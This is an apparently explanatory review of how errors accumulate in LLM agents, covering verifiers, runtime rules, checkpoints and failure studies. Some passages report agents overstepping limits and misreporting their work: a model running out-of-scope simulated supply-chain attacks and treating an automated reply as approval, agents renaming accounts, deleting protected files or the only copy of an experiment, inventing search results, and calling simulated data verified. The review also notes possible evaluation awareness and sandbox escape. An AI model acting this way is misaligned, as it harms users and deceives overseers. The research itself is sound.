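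### How a scorer's errors add up

Let V be the true probability that the model, continuing on its own, will turn a partial solution into an acceptable output. V extends the quantity c(v) from grammar-aligned decoding to any kind of check. As before, weighting each next step by V yields acceptable outputs in the same relative proportions as the model would produce them unaided.

Small errors in V can spoil this. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes the letters a, b and c at random, where an output is acceptable if it contains no c. Each letter in a correct sample is equally likely to be a or b. Suppose the scorer overrates any partial output that ends in a by 10%. The software then picks a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The difference is hard to notice over 100 letters, but over 10,000, a correct sample almost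 always has between 4,850 and 5,150 a's, while the steered one has 5,238 on average.

Every output in that example is still acceptable, and only the proportions are wrong. In another of their examples, quality falls. A model writes zeros and ones at random, and the target distribution favours ones, which should be 73% of the digits. If the score for each digit arrives one digit late, both candidates for the next digit get the same score, and the steered model writes ones only 50% of the time, as it would without a scorer.

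A late score still contains information about the previous digit, and backtracking can use it. In the researchers' method, VGB, the software either adds a step or deletes the last one. The probability of adding a step is proportional to the model's probability for that step times the score of the extended solution. The probability of deleting is proportional to the score of the current solution. If the scorer overrates a partial solution, the software reaches it too often but also backs out of it too often, and the two effects cancel out.

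In the flight example, every hotel that goes with flight A scores zero, so VGB has to delete A and return to the start. If the model assigns the three flights equal probability, VGB has a 23% chance of picking C on each visit to the start, so it eventually does.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that VGB's finished outputs approach the right distribution even if the scorer is wrong by a constant factor at every intermediate step. The proof requires an exact check of the finished output. Without one, they can show only that VGB gives typical good outputs a reasonable share of the probability. The method is also slow. The number of moves grows at least with the square of the number of steps, so 1,000 steps take about a million moves, ignoring constant factors.

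The tests of VGB were small. In one, a model with half a billion parameters wrote 32-token sentences without the letter "e". GPT-4o mini rated the sentences from VGB more coherent than those from ordinary masking over a wide range of settings. When the model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB came closer to the right mix of lengths but did no better on the mix of data types.

*Rollout Roulette* (2025) argues that particle methods may tolerate a flawed scorer better than beam search because they don't always follow the highest score. But *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that learned scorers tend to be overconfident, which can fill the set of particles with copies of one partial solution too soon. The paper's variant keeps the set diverse for longer. With a small Qwen3 model on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition,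 it beat the standard method for every number of particles tested.

Backtracking can raise the chance of recovery in Miranda's two-state chain, but only for drafts, because deleting text does not undo an action already taken, such as making a booking.

### When more samples stop helping

The simplest way to use a verifier is to generate complete solutions until one passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) pointed out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that a verifier that sometimes accepts wrong solutions limits the accuracy of this method, because more attempts make it more likely that some solution passes without making a passing solution more likely to be right.

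Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. Let p be the probability that an attempt is right, τ the probability that the verifier accepts a right attempt, and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt passes with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the software makes N attempts and submits one of the accepted ones at random, the submitted solution is right with probability

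$$S_N = \frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one attempt passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction in front is the share of accepted attempts that are right, and N doesn't affect it. With p = 0.2, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the ceiling is 0.18/0.22, or 82%.

| Attempts | At least one attempt is right | The submitted solution is right |
|---|---|---|
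| 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 5 | 67% | 58% |
| 10 | 89% | 75% |
| 20 | 99% | 81% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 82% |

Halving f would raise the ceiling to 90%, which extra attempts could not do. The ceiling is much lower on hard problems. If only 2% of attempts are right, it falls to 27%, because most attempts that pass are wrong. A task with 20 steps, each with a ceiling of 82% and no later repair, would succeed about 2% of the time. A proof checker has an f of zero, so its ceiling is 100% for any problem where the model sometimes finds a proof that the checker accepts.

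#### Tests that accept wrong programs

Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They used its original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For several models, even unlimited attempts could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o. When they also applied a penalty for each wrong program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it could be zero if the penalty exceeded the benefit of a correct program.

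Iyengar found what looks like the opposite on the same tasks. Wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the tests 1.5% of the time, compared with 31% for GPT-4o. Both results can be true because a strong model makes far fewer mistakes, even though its mistakes are harder for tests to catch. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the tests accepted every correct program, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

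#### Judges that make the same mistakes

Collecting more judgements from language models may not help, because the judges can make the same mistakes. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and found that a third of them were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one changed the success rate by at most 0.3 percentage points. On the GPQA science questions, where the judges were less often wrong together, it added 1.2 to 4.8 points.

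A strict verifier can lower the success rate when there are few attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, a coding agent solved 32.5% with a single attempt at each. When a language model rejected the attempts it rated unlikely to be right, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the model also rejected correct solutions and the agent had no second attempt. With four or more attempts per problem, a stricter filter became worthwhile.

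### Steering through activations

Verifiers choose among pieces of text, whereas activation steering changes a network's activations as it generates text. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a version in which researchers run a model and a further-trained copy on the same prompts, average the difference between their activations at a given layer, and add a scaled version of that average during generation. Vectors from copies trained on a narrow task caused misaligned behaviour in other areas. *Mind Your Own Role* (2026) warns that steering applied everywhere may disturb behaviour that needed no correction, and describes methods that steer only when a detector finds a problem. There is little evidence from tasks with many steps. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) shows a household task that took an agent 33 steps without steering and fewer with it. In tests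 on robots, *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) found that when steered runs failed, their activations had shifted only partly towards those of successful runs or had returned to the pattern of unsteered failures. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) studied models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and did not test long contexts or steering over several turns.

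## Blocking disallowed actions and undoing wrong ones

Deleting a tool call from the model's output does not undo the call's effects, so software has to check the call against a rule before running it or try to restore an earlier state afterwards.

### A rule for a refund agent

A runtime rule has three parts: an event that triggers it, a condition on the proposed call and the current state, and a response. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for such rules. Suppose a shop lets an agent issue refunds but wants a supervisor to approve any refund on goods delivered more than 30 days ago. In AgentSpec's syntax, the rule would look roughly like this:

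```
rule @late_refund
trigger issue_refund
check delivered_over_30_days_ago
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The developer writes the condition as a short function in ordinary code. Here it takes the order number from the proposed call and looks up the delivery date in the shop's records.

Suppose the agent proposes a €60 refund on order 4471. The software pauses the call, the function finds that the goods arrived 12 days ago, and the refund goes ahead. Another customer claims that order 3920 arrived last week. The agent believes the customer and proposes a refund, but the records show that the order was delivered 45 days ago. The software pauses this call too, and the supervisor refuses it before any money is paid. A grammar would have allowed both calls because both are well formed.

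AgentSpec offers three other responses. The software can end the run, carry out a preset action instead (such as opening a support ticket), or tell the model which rule it broke and let it plan another action. The choice matters on long tasks because wrongly blocked calls accumulate, as errors do. A rule that wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate calls will interrupt 63% of 100-call runs at least once. Ending the run leaves the task unfinished, while letting the agent try something else only delays it.

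### Rules written by people

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written AgentSpec rules by giving a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as posting sensitive files online. The agent wrote programs for 422 of the instructions. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, and the researchers, acting as the user, judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run.

The rules missed 89 programs, but most of these were in two categories where the code did not contain the flaw the agent was instructed to include. Without those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%, which fits the paper's claim of over 90%. Most of the remaining misses were programs with side-channel vulnerabilities, which leak secrets indirectly, for instance through the time a calculation takes.

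The coding test did not measure how often the rules would interrupt ordinary work, but a test with a household robot did. With rules, the robot carried out no dangerous instructions in any of the ten categories, compared with as many as 79% in a category without them. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, a relative drop of about 7%. Checking the rules took a few milliseconds, compared with an average of about 10 seconds for a robot task and 25 seconds for a coding task.

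The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results show that rules can stop hazards a developer has foreseen. A rule also has to match the action however the agent performs it. A refund tool gives the agent one way to issue a refund, but a coding agent can delete a file in many ways, and a check for one command will miss the others.

### Rules and judgements from models

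Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. They gave it three sample rules and, for the coding and robot tests, a tenth of the risky cases. Its rules caught 87.26% of the risky code in the remaining cases. Some rules were too narrow and protected only the configuration files named in the examples. Others were too broad, such as a rule meant to prevent unsafe pouring that banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

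In a driving test, hand-written rules prevented violations in all eight scenarios, while rules written by o1 prevented them in five. One of o1's rules made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres, whereas the hand-written version adjusted the distances for following and overtaking.

The robot results are harder to interpret because the paper reports them inconsistently. It gives a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. By the usual definitions, nearly everything the rules blocked was dangerous, but 29% of the dangerous cases got through. Elsewhere the paper gives 95.56% as the share of dangerous cases that the rules stopped, which would be the recall, not the precision.

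A rule that a model writes in advance is fixed code, which a person can read and correct before using it. A model can also judge each action as the agent proposes it. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a four-billion-parameter monitor to review every tool call that a coding agent proposed. With the monitor, GPT-5.4's success rate on 82 engineering tasks fell from 62.2% to 34.1%, while the weaker GPT-5.4 mini's rose slightly, from 33.7% to 36.2%.

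The researchers don't report how many of the rejected actions were legitimate. In the one example they publish, the monitor seems to have been right, because the agent was about to rewrite a reference file it had been told not to change. But the software also blocked an action whenever the monitor crashed or gave an unreadable answer. A larger monitor might have made better decisions.

### A limit that no single call exceeds

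Some rules fail because they check only one call at a time. Suppose the shop wants a supervisor to approve any refunds beyond €100 per customer per day, and the developer writes a rule that holds every refund above €100. If a customer returns four €40 items in one day and the agent refunds them separately, the rule holds none of the refunds, even though they total €160.

| Refund | Amount | Total if all go ahead | Rule on each call | Rule on the daily total |
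|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €40 | €40 | Allow | Allow |
| Second | €40 | €80 | Allow | Allow |
| Third | €40 | €120 | Allow | Hold |
| Fourth | €40 | €160 | Allow | Hold |

The agent need not be trying to evade the rule, since refunding items one at a time is a natural way to work. To enforce the limit L, the software has to add the proposed refund $a_t$ to those already issued that day and allow it only if

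$$a_1 + a_2 + \cdots + a_{t-1} + a_t \le L$$

A condition in AgentSpec can use the whole trajectory, as the checks in *AgentLTL* do, so a developer could write this rule in either system. But the total would restart at zero if the customer began a second conversation, so the shop needs a shared record for each customer. The software also has to reserve the refund amount before it releases the call. Otherwise, two agents that each propose a €20 refund when the total is €80 could both pass the check and bring the total to €120.

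### Disallowed actions that are likely

A disallowed action need not be improbable, so removing unlikely tokens or taking a vote may not prevent it.

In September 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out simulated supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people use. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, although the targets were outside the scope of its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which normally block this kind of activity, were off during the tests.

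Even after AISI changed the prompt to restrict the task explicitly to a list of local systems, Astra occasionally attacked simulated internet targets. A network rule that blocks every address not on the list would enforce the same limit in software.

Astra often asked for permission before acting and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Software should therefore enforce any approval rule by holding the call until a person answers, rather than relying on the model to interpret a message.

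Astra may have noticed that the environment was simulated and behaved differently as a result, which AISI considers the main limitation of the results. But AISI has disclosed an incident during its own cyber testing in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It warns that sandboxing, which confines an agent to an isolated environment, could become less reliable as models get better at escaping.

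### Returning to a checkpoint

When a wrong action gets through, the agent may be able to return to an earlier state. Before each model output, AgentRewind saves a checkpoint of the agent's context and the files in its working folder.

The agent itself decides when to go back. It asks for a list of earlier checkpoints, picks one, and writes a note about what it learned from the failed attempt. The software then restores the files and context to that checkpoint, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

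Zhuang and colleagues tested this on the 82 engineering tasks they had used for the monitor. Each task has between five and 12 requirements. Whenever the agent submits its work, a program reports the first requirement it has not met, and the run ends after five consecutive failures on the same one. These are the success rates, averaged over three runs:

| After a failed submission, the agent can | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
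|---|---|---|
| Only continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Only restart from the beginning, with a record of past failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue or return to a checkpoint | 87.8% | 51.2% |

For GPT-5.4 mini, the advantage of rewinding over restarting was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It helped modestly on the shortest tasks and much more on longer ones. Rewinding also raised GPT-5.4's success rate by 16 and 23 percentage points in two other agent programs.

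One task shows how both continuing and restarting can fail. The agent had to repair an astronomy library and catalogue a set of images, including six deliberately damaged files that had to stay unchanged. When GPT-5.4 mini ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, the program overwrote the damaged files. An agent that could only continue tried to recreate them but could not match the originals. An agent that restarted got the files back but lost its repairs each time, and all 26 restarts failed. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the catalogue program, kept its repairs, and met all ten requirements.

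The researchers built this benchmark themselves, and many of its tasks involve operations that ordinary tools can't reverse, which favors a method that can. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 command-line tasks, AgentRewind succeeded on 83.1%, compared with 78.7% for continuing without rewinding, a difference of only four tasks. Rewinding also often fails to rescue a run that is already stuck. Starting from 50 failed end states, agents with AgentRewind completed the task 30% of the time, compared with 8% for agents that could only continue.

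Restoring only part of a checkpoint worked much less well. When the software restored the context but not the files, GPT-5.4's success rate was 43.9%, lower than with no rewinding. The agent then had no record of changes that were still in its files. When the software restored the files but left the failed attempt in the context, the rate was 65.9%. This fits the running-sum experiments, in which a model's earlier mistakes led it to make more, but the mismatch between the context and the files could also explain it. Without the agent's note, the rate was 51.2%, probably because agents repeated decisions that had already failed.

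### Payments that survive a rewind

AgentRewind can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. It restores the steps before the checkpoint from a log without running them again, so only a payment made after the checkpoint can repeat.

Suppose the refund agent saves a checkpoint, issues a €60 refund, and then corrupts the customer's case file. Returning to the checkpoint repairs the file but also removes the refund from the agent's context. The customer still has the money, but the agent's next planned step is to issue the refund, so it pays another €60. The agent's note may prevent this, but only if the model recorded the first payment there and acts on it.

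A duplicate check is more reliable. Each refund request carries an identifier, and the payment service records the ones it has processed. If the same identifier arrives again, the service returns the first result without paying again. The identifier must be the same on both attempts, so software should derive it from the order and the item rather than let the agent invent a new one. The same check would prevent the second airline booking in the Lisbon example, where the first booking succeeded but its confirmation never arrived.

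A duplicate check doesn't correct a payment that was wrong the first time. If the agent refunded €80 instead of €60, the shop needs a compensating action, a new action that offsets the earlier one, such as charging the customer €20. Compensation can fail or cost money, as when an airline charges for a cancellation, and it can't undo some actions, such as sending an email that a client has already read.

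Rewinding can also defeat a spending limit. If the agent keeps the daily refund total in its working folder, returning to a checkpoint restores the earlier total but doesn't reverse the refunds paid since then. The total therefore has to be stored where a rewind can't change it.

### Training for recovery

In the AgentRewind tests, an outside program reported to the agent that its work had failed. Many agents have no such program and must notice their own mistakes. Li and Cai (2026), in *ReflectPO*, measured how often the small open model Qwen3-8B does so on two tests of tool use. By the judgment of a stronger model, 84% of the runs contained errors, and Qwen3-8B later corrected only 18.74% of its wrong steps.

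ReflectPO uses reinforcement learning to train agents to recover from mistakes. It looks for places where attempts at the same task diverged and led to different results, or where the agent repeated itself in a loop. A stronger model writes a hint about the problem. ReflectPO then restores the environment to a point after the mistake, and the agent continues with the hint in its context. Training reinforces the new actions if the run ends with a better score than the original. This update leaves the hint out of the context so that the model learns to recover without it.

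Qwen3-8B's overall score rose from 39.6 to 45.4, while the best of the other training methods reached 42.8. The model corrected only 2.49 percentage points more of its wrong steps than with Reinforce++, which had left that share largely unchanged. About four in five wrong steps still went uncorrected, and much of the improvement probably came from making fewer errors.

In one of Li and Cai's examples, a user asks for a budget limit worth 20,000 RMB. The agent converts the amount to $2,857.14 but then sets the limit at $20,000. It corrects the limit in its next call, before spending anything.

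## Where errors entered in failed agent runs, and which checks would have caught them

Returning to a checkpoint helps only if someone notices the mistake and knows roughly when it happened. To find out how often agents notice, researchers have read the trajectories of failed runs and marked where each first went wrong. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this for 95 failures of six multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide up a task and message each other.

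### A message to the wrong colleague

The paper's opening example comes from a simulated software company and is not one of the 95. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. Instead of looking up Turner, it used its administrator access to the company chat to change the name on its own account to "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague.

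For the remaining 81 turns, the agent reported that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and ended with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name. Two of its observations contained evidence of the mistake, but the agent did not react to either.

Most of the 81 turns look reasonable on their own, because waiting for an answer is sensible if the right person has the question. A rule against editing the user directory would have stopped the agent from renaming the account but not from messaging the wrong person. A limit on repeated waiting would have ended the run sooner. Restoring the agent's context would not have restored the account name, because the chat system stores the name.

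### How early the first fault came

Of the 95 runs, 88 come from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts to answer research questions, and seven come from a second collection. Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs four specialised agents, produced 29 of the Who&When runs. CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team for each question, produced the other 59.

For each run, Anthropic's model Claude read the whole trajectory and filled in a form with 38 fields. The most important field was the origin, the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure. In 42% of runs, the origin was a wrong decision by an agent that had enough information. In 26%, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it had never run. In 11%, an agent misread or overlooked something it had observed.

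In the 88 Who&When runs, the median origin of the error was 18% of the way through, or step nine of a 50-step run. The median gap between the origin and the visible failure was 67% of the run. Who&When also includes human labels for the decisive step, the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. The origin Claude identified matched that step in 40 runs and came earlier in 37, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption that an agent later acted on. In the other 11 runs, the human-labelled step came first, and most of those steps were real errors that the agents later repaired.

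First mistakes do not always come so early. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 agent runs, and built a benchmark called TRAVERSE from some of these runs. In TRAVERSE's failed terminal tasks, where an agent works by typing commands, the median first mistake was at step 7 and the median run had 24 steps. In failed software repairs, the median first mistake was at step 14 and the median run had 23 steps, so the mistake typically came in the second half. Part of the difference may come from how Rahman and colleagues define a mistake, because they do not count reading a file as a possible mistake, and coding agents usually start by reading.

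### Evidence that agents did not use

In 68 of the 95 multi-agent runs (72%), something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those 68 runs. In 41, an agent had the evidence in its context and never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. Together, these two groups make up 88% of the 68 runs. In one of the 19, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

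An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%). The system responded in some way in 34 runs, including at least five where nothing had clearly flagged the error. Four of these responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. Magentic-One's orchestrator, for instance, often detected that the agents were looping and ordered a different next action, but the false assumption behind the loop remained, so the loop returned in another form.

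The study found no successful responses because the collections contain only failed runs, and the origin is by definition a fault that carried through to the failure. If an agent fully repaired an error, the run either succeeded, and so was never collected, or failed for another reason, which was then recorded as the origin. The 11 runs with an earlier human label include repairs of this kind. The study can therefore describe unsuccessful responses but can't measure how often agents respond successfully. The 88% figure has the same weakness, because runs in which an agent used the evidence well are more likely to have succeeded, and so to have been excluded.

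### Which controls could have reached the faults

Claude also listed every control that could have both observed the fault and acted on the part of the system it affected. These were the most common:

| Control | Share of runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74% |
| A goal and limits fixed before the run starts | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
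| A rule for ending stalled runs | 40% |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Rules that check each tool call | 32% |
| Tests | 21% |

Recording sources was the most direct check in 20 runs, more than any other check, mainly because a rule against storing unsourced facts would have rejected the invented ones.

In 35 of the 95 runs, restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough to recover. In four, the error had already reached state shared with other agents. In the other 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would probably have repeated it. This fits the AgentRewind experiments, in which rewinding worked much less well when the agent had no note about its failed attempt.

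Nobody reran the agents with any of these controls, so the percentages are judgements about what a control could have detected. The TRAVERSE results suggest that a real judge would catch much less than 74%. Rahman and colleagues gave six leading models complete trajectories and asked them to find the first mistake. The best model found the exact step in 26.8% of failed software runs, and the best on terminal tasks found it in 32.3%. The models were better at deciding whether a run contained a mistake, but each had a bias. On software runs, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 68% of the flawed ones, and 39% of the runs that GPT-5.5 flagged were correct. A judge working during a run would have even less information, because it could not see the later steps.

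These results are also a reason for caution about the labels Claude produced for Wang and colleagues. In the TRAVERSE tests, Claude Opus 4.6 found the exact first mistake in only 7.2% of failed software runs. The multi-agent study used a more detailed protocol and mostly shorter runs, and the step Claude marked as the error's origin was within one step of the human label in 59% of cases. But the researchers have not yet had people annotate the same runs with the same protocol.

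A judge is also less useful if it relies on the same evidence as the agent. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Zanolini on monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors used a source of evidence that they shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted the monitors' votes blocked 7.4%.

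### An answer that no agent wrote

Some of the Magentic-One runs stopped because of a constraint, the model provider's content filter, which blocks requests it classes as harmful. The orchestrator regularly asks its model for a progress report, and in these runs the filter rejected that request and returned an error. The surrounding software then printed a "FINAL ANSWER" that no agent had produced.

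A text search of all 184 Who&When runs, done without relying on Claude's judgement, found this crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs and none of the 126 CaptainAgent runs. In 25 of the 26, the software still issued an answer after the crash. Human annotators blamed the orchestrator for four of those 25 failures and another agent, usually the one that browses the web, for the other 21. Developers use these labels to test programs that diagnose failures, so a program can score well by attributing a failure to the browsing agent when the filter ended the run.

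Without the filter, the system would not necessarily have got 26 more answers right. In the runs that Claude annotated, the failure never originated in the fallback answer, so the agents may already have made a mistake before the crash. But the crash removed any chance of recovery, and the fallback answer then hid the crash. If the software had reported the error instead, someone could have restarted the run or reworded the request.

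### After the first mistake

Rahman and colleagues collected successful runs as well as failed ones, so their data can be used to estimate how often agents recover from mistakes. The runs cover 1,851 terminal tasks, 565 software repairs and 102 analyses of biological data. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A run counts as recovered if the agent makes a mistake but still solves the task.

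Of the runs in which an agent made a mistake, 69.5% never recovered after the first one. Based on language models' assessments of what the agents wrote after the mistake, the agent never noticed it in 38.5% of runs and kept acting without correcting it in 72.6%. All three problems occurred in only 13.7% of runs. Agents that noticed a mistake had usually received an error message. Without one, agents noticed the mistake in about one run in seven.

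Noticing their first mistake made little difference to whether agents solved the task. In software repair, they solved it in 76% of runs either way. In terminal tasks, they solved it in 18% of runs if they had noticed and 16% if they had not. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap between the two kinds of task to feedback. A coding agent can tell from a failing test that something is wrong even if it has not identified the mistake, and a passing test confirms the repair. Terminal tasks often provide no such check. This explanation is plausible, but the tasks also differ in difficulty, and the study did not vary the feedback on a fixed set of tasks.

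Errors also came in clusters. In software repair, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Self-conditioning may contribute, but a single false assumption can also make several steps in a row wrong, and hard tasks produce more errors throughout.

Wang and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how much recovery matters. At each step, an agent that is on track has a 3% chance of making an error, and an agent that has made one has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. If the agent can never recover from an error, it has an 11% chance of avoiding irreversible failure for 100 steps. Halving the error rate would raise that chance to 31%. At the original error rate, giving the agent a 25% chance of recovering at each step after an error would raise it to 64%.

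In about 43% of the failed runs, the annotators found no single mistake that sent the agent off course. Rahman and colleagues call their recovery and detection figures directional, and their preprint still has placeholders for some of the supporting analysis.

Depending on the judge model, 3 to 14 of the runs scored as solved included an irreversible, destructive action. In one run, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

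### Choosing among finished runs

To improve on the general-purpose judges, Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a four-billion-parameter verifier that labels each step of a run as correct or incorrect. They trained it first on 1,904 labelled runs with written explanations, then with reinforcement learning.

The reward for reinforcement learning needed some care, because most steps are correct and a model can therefore look accurate by approving everything. Let $R_c$ be the share of correct steps that the verifier approves and $R_i$ the share of incorrect steps that it catches. A verifier that approves every step has an $R_c$ of 1 and an $R_i$ of 0. The average of the two would give it a score of 0.5. The researchers used the product instead, which gives it zero. For a failed run, the full reward was

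$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,v$$

where v is 1 if the verifier is right about whether the run as a whole contains an error, and 0 otherwise. The second term rewards some progress before the verifier has learned to find individual mistakes.

An agent makes several complete attempts at a task, Scout scores each attempt, and the software keeps the highest-scoring one. Scout does not correct a run in progress.

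| Test | Single attempt | Attempt chosen by Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| BixBench (biological data) | 50.1% | 53.2% |

The gain on Terminal-Bench is seven or eight of its 89 tasks. The much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.3% when choosing among the same attempts. The SWE-bench baseline is Claude Opus 4.6, but the best single agent in the comparison was Gemini 3.5 Flash, which solved 76.8% with one attempt, 1.2 points less than Scout. Scout was not trained on BixBench, which suggests that some of its skill carries over to new kinds of task.

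Like pass@k, this approach suits only tasks an agent can safely repeat, such as repairing a copy of a program. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a verifier could also flag a mistake as it happens, so that the agent can back out, but they have not tested this.

### Where longer tasks break down

Agents can also handle more extra length in some domains than in others. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks in four domains by inserting necessary steps or combining several tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 runs, mainly with GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet.

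In every domain, success fell sharply beyond some task length. Web agents failed after very small extensions to their tasks, while agents working with operating systems and databases kept moderate success rates for longer. An extension can add more actions in one domain than in another, so these results don't show which agents can complete the most steps.

The steepest published decline was in a simulation where two robot arms moved coloured cubes:

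| Task length | GPT-5 variants | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Second | 40.7% | 25.9% |
| Third | 25.9% | 11.1% |
| Longest | 7.4% | 3.7% |

With a constant error rate per step, a fall from 92.6% to 40.7% would require the second level to be about 12 times as long as the first. The test design may explain part of the decline. The model wrote its whole plan before the simulator carried it out, so the model could not see a dropped cube and pick it up. The test was also small, since the percentages match nine tasks with three runs each.

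A language model sorted the failed runs from all four domains into seven categories. Faults that arose during the run, such as bad plans, misread instructions and accumulated mistakes, made up 72.5%. Memory limits, forgotten constraints and false assumptions made up the rest. Wang, Bai and colleagues compared the model's labels with one person's on 40 runs and found strong agreement, with a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two people who labelled 40 runs agreed less, with a kappa of 0.61, so the boundaries between categories are partly subjective.

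One paper concludes that planning errors and forgotten constraints become more important as tasks get longer. In one example, a user tells an agent early on not to modify sensitive system files. Much later, the agent writes and runs a script that deletes one, although the instruction is still in its context. A file permission that denies the agent write access would prevent the deletion, however long the run.

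## Repeated runs of the same task: how consistent agents are

A file permission works the same way on every run, but most of an agent's behaviour can vary, so a request that succeeds today may fail tomorrow. "Staying within acceptable bounds" could mean that an agent succeeds often enough on average, succeeds on every attempt at a given task, or never fails seriously. Most published scores are averages, so readers can't use them to tell which of these is true.

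### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents each complete 80% of a company's tasks. One is inconsistent and has an 80% chance of success on every task, while the other consistently completes the same 80% of the tasks and fails the rest.

| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| A single run succeeds | 80% | 80% |
| All eight runs of a task succeed (pass^8) | 17% | 80% |
| At least one of eight runs succeeds | almost 100% | 80% |

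If the company can detect failures and safely repeat the task, the erratic agent will eventually complete nearly every task. The steady agent is better for unsupervised work if the company can identify the tasks it fails and give them to people. Otherwise, the customers who need those tasks done will get a wrong answer every time they ask.

### Twelve measures of reliability

In aviation and nuclear power, engineers treat reliability as several properties rather than a single success rate. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, apply this approach to agents, with twelve measures in four dimensions:

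| Dimension | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | How far repeated runs agree in outcome, types of action, order of actions, and resources used |
| Robustness | Accuracy with tool faults, reformatted data or reworded requests, each as a share of normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score that combines the two |
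| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

For outcome consistency, let $\hat p_t$ be the share of runs of task t that succeed, and T the number of tasks. The score is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

With enough runs, the erratic agent scores 0.36 and the steady agent scores 1. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, but leaves out safety because an average can hide rare disasters. The separate safety score partly shares this weakness, since an agent that commits the most serious kind of violation in 1% of tasks still scores 0.99.

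Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tasks were 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline requests from τ-bench. They excluded the other 24 airline requests because earlier research had found errors in them. Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 if its interface allowed that setting. In further runs, the researchers reworded the requests, renamed data fields, and injected faults such as timeouts into a fifth of the tool calls.

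Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over two years. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run, but in a different order.

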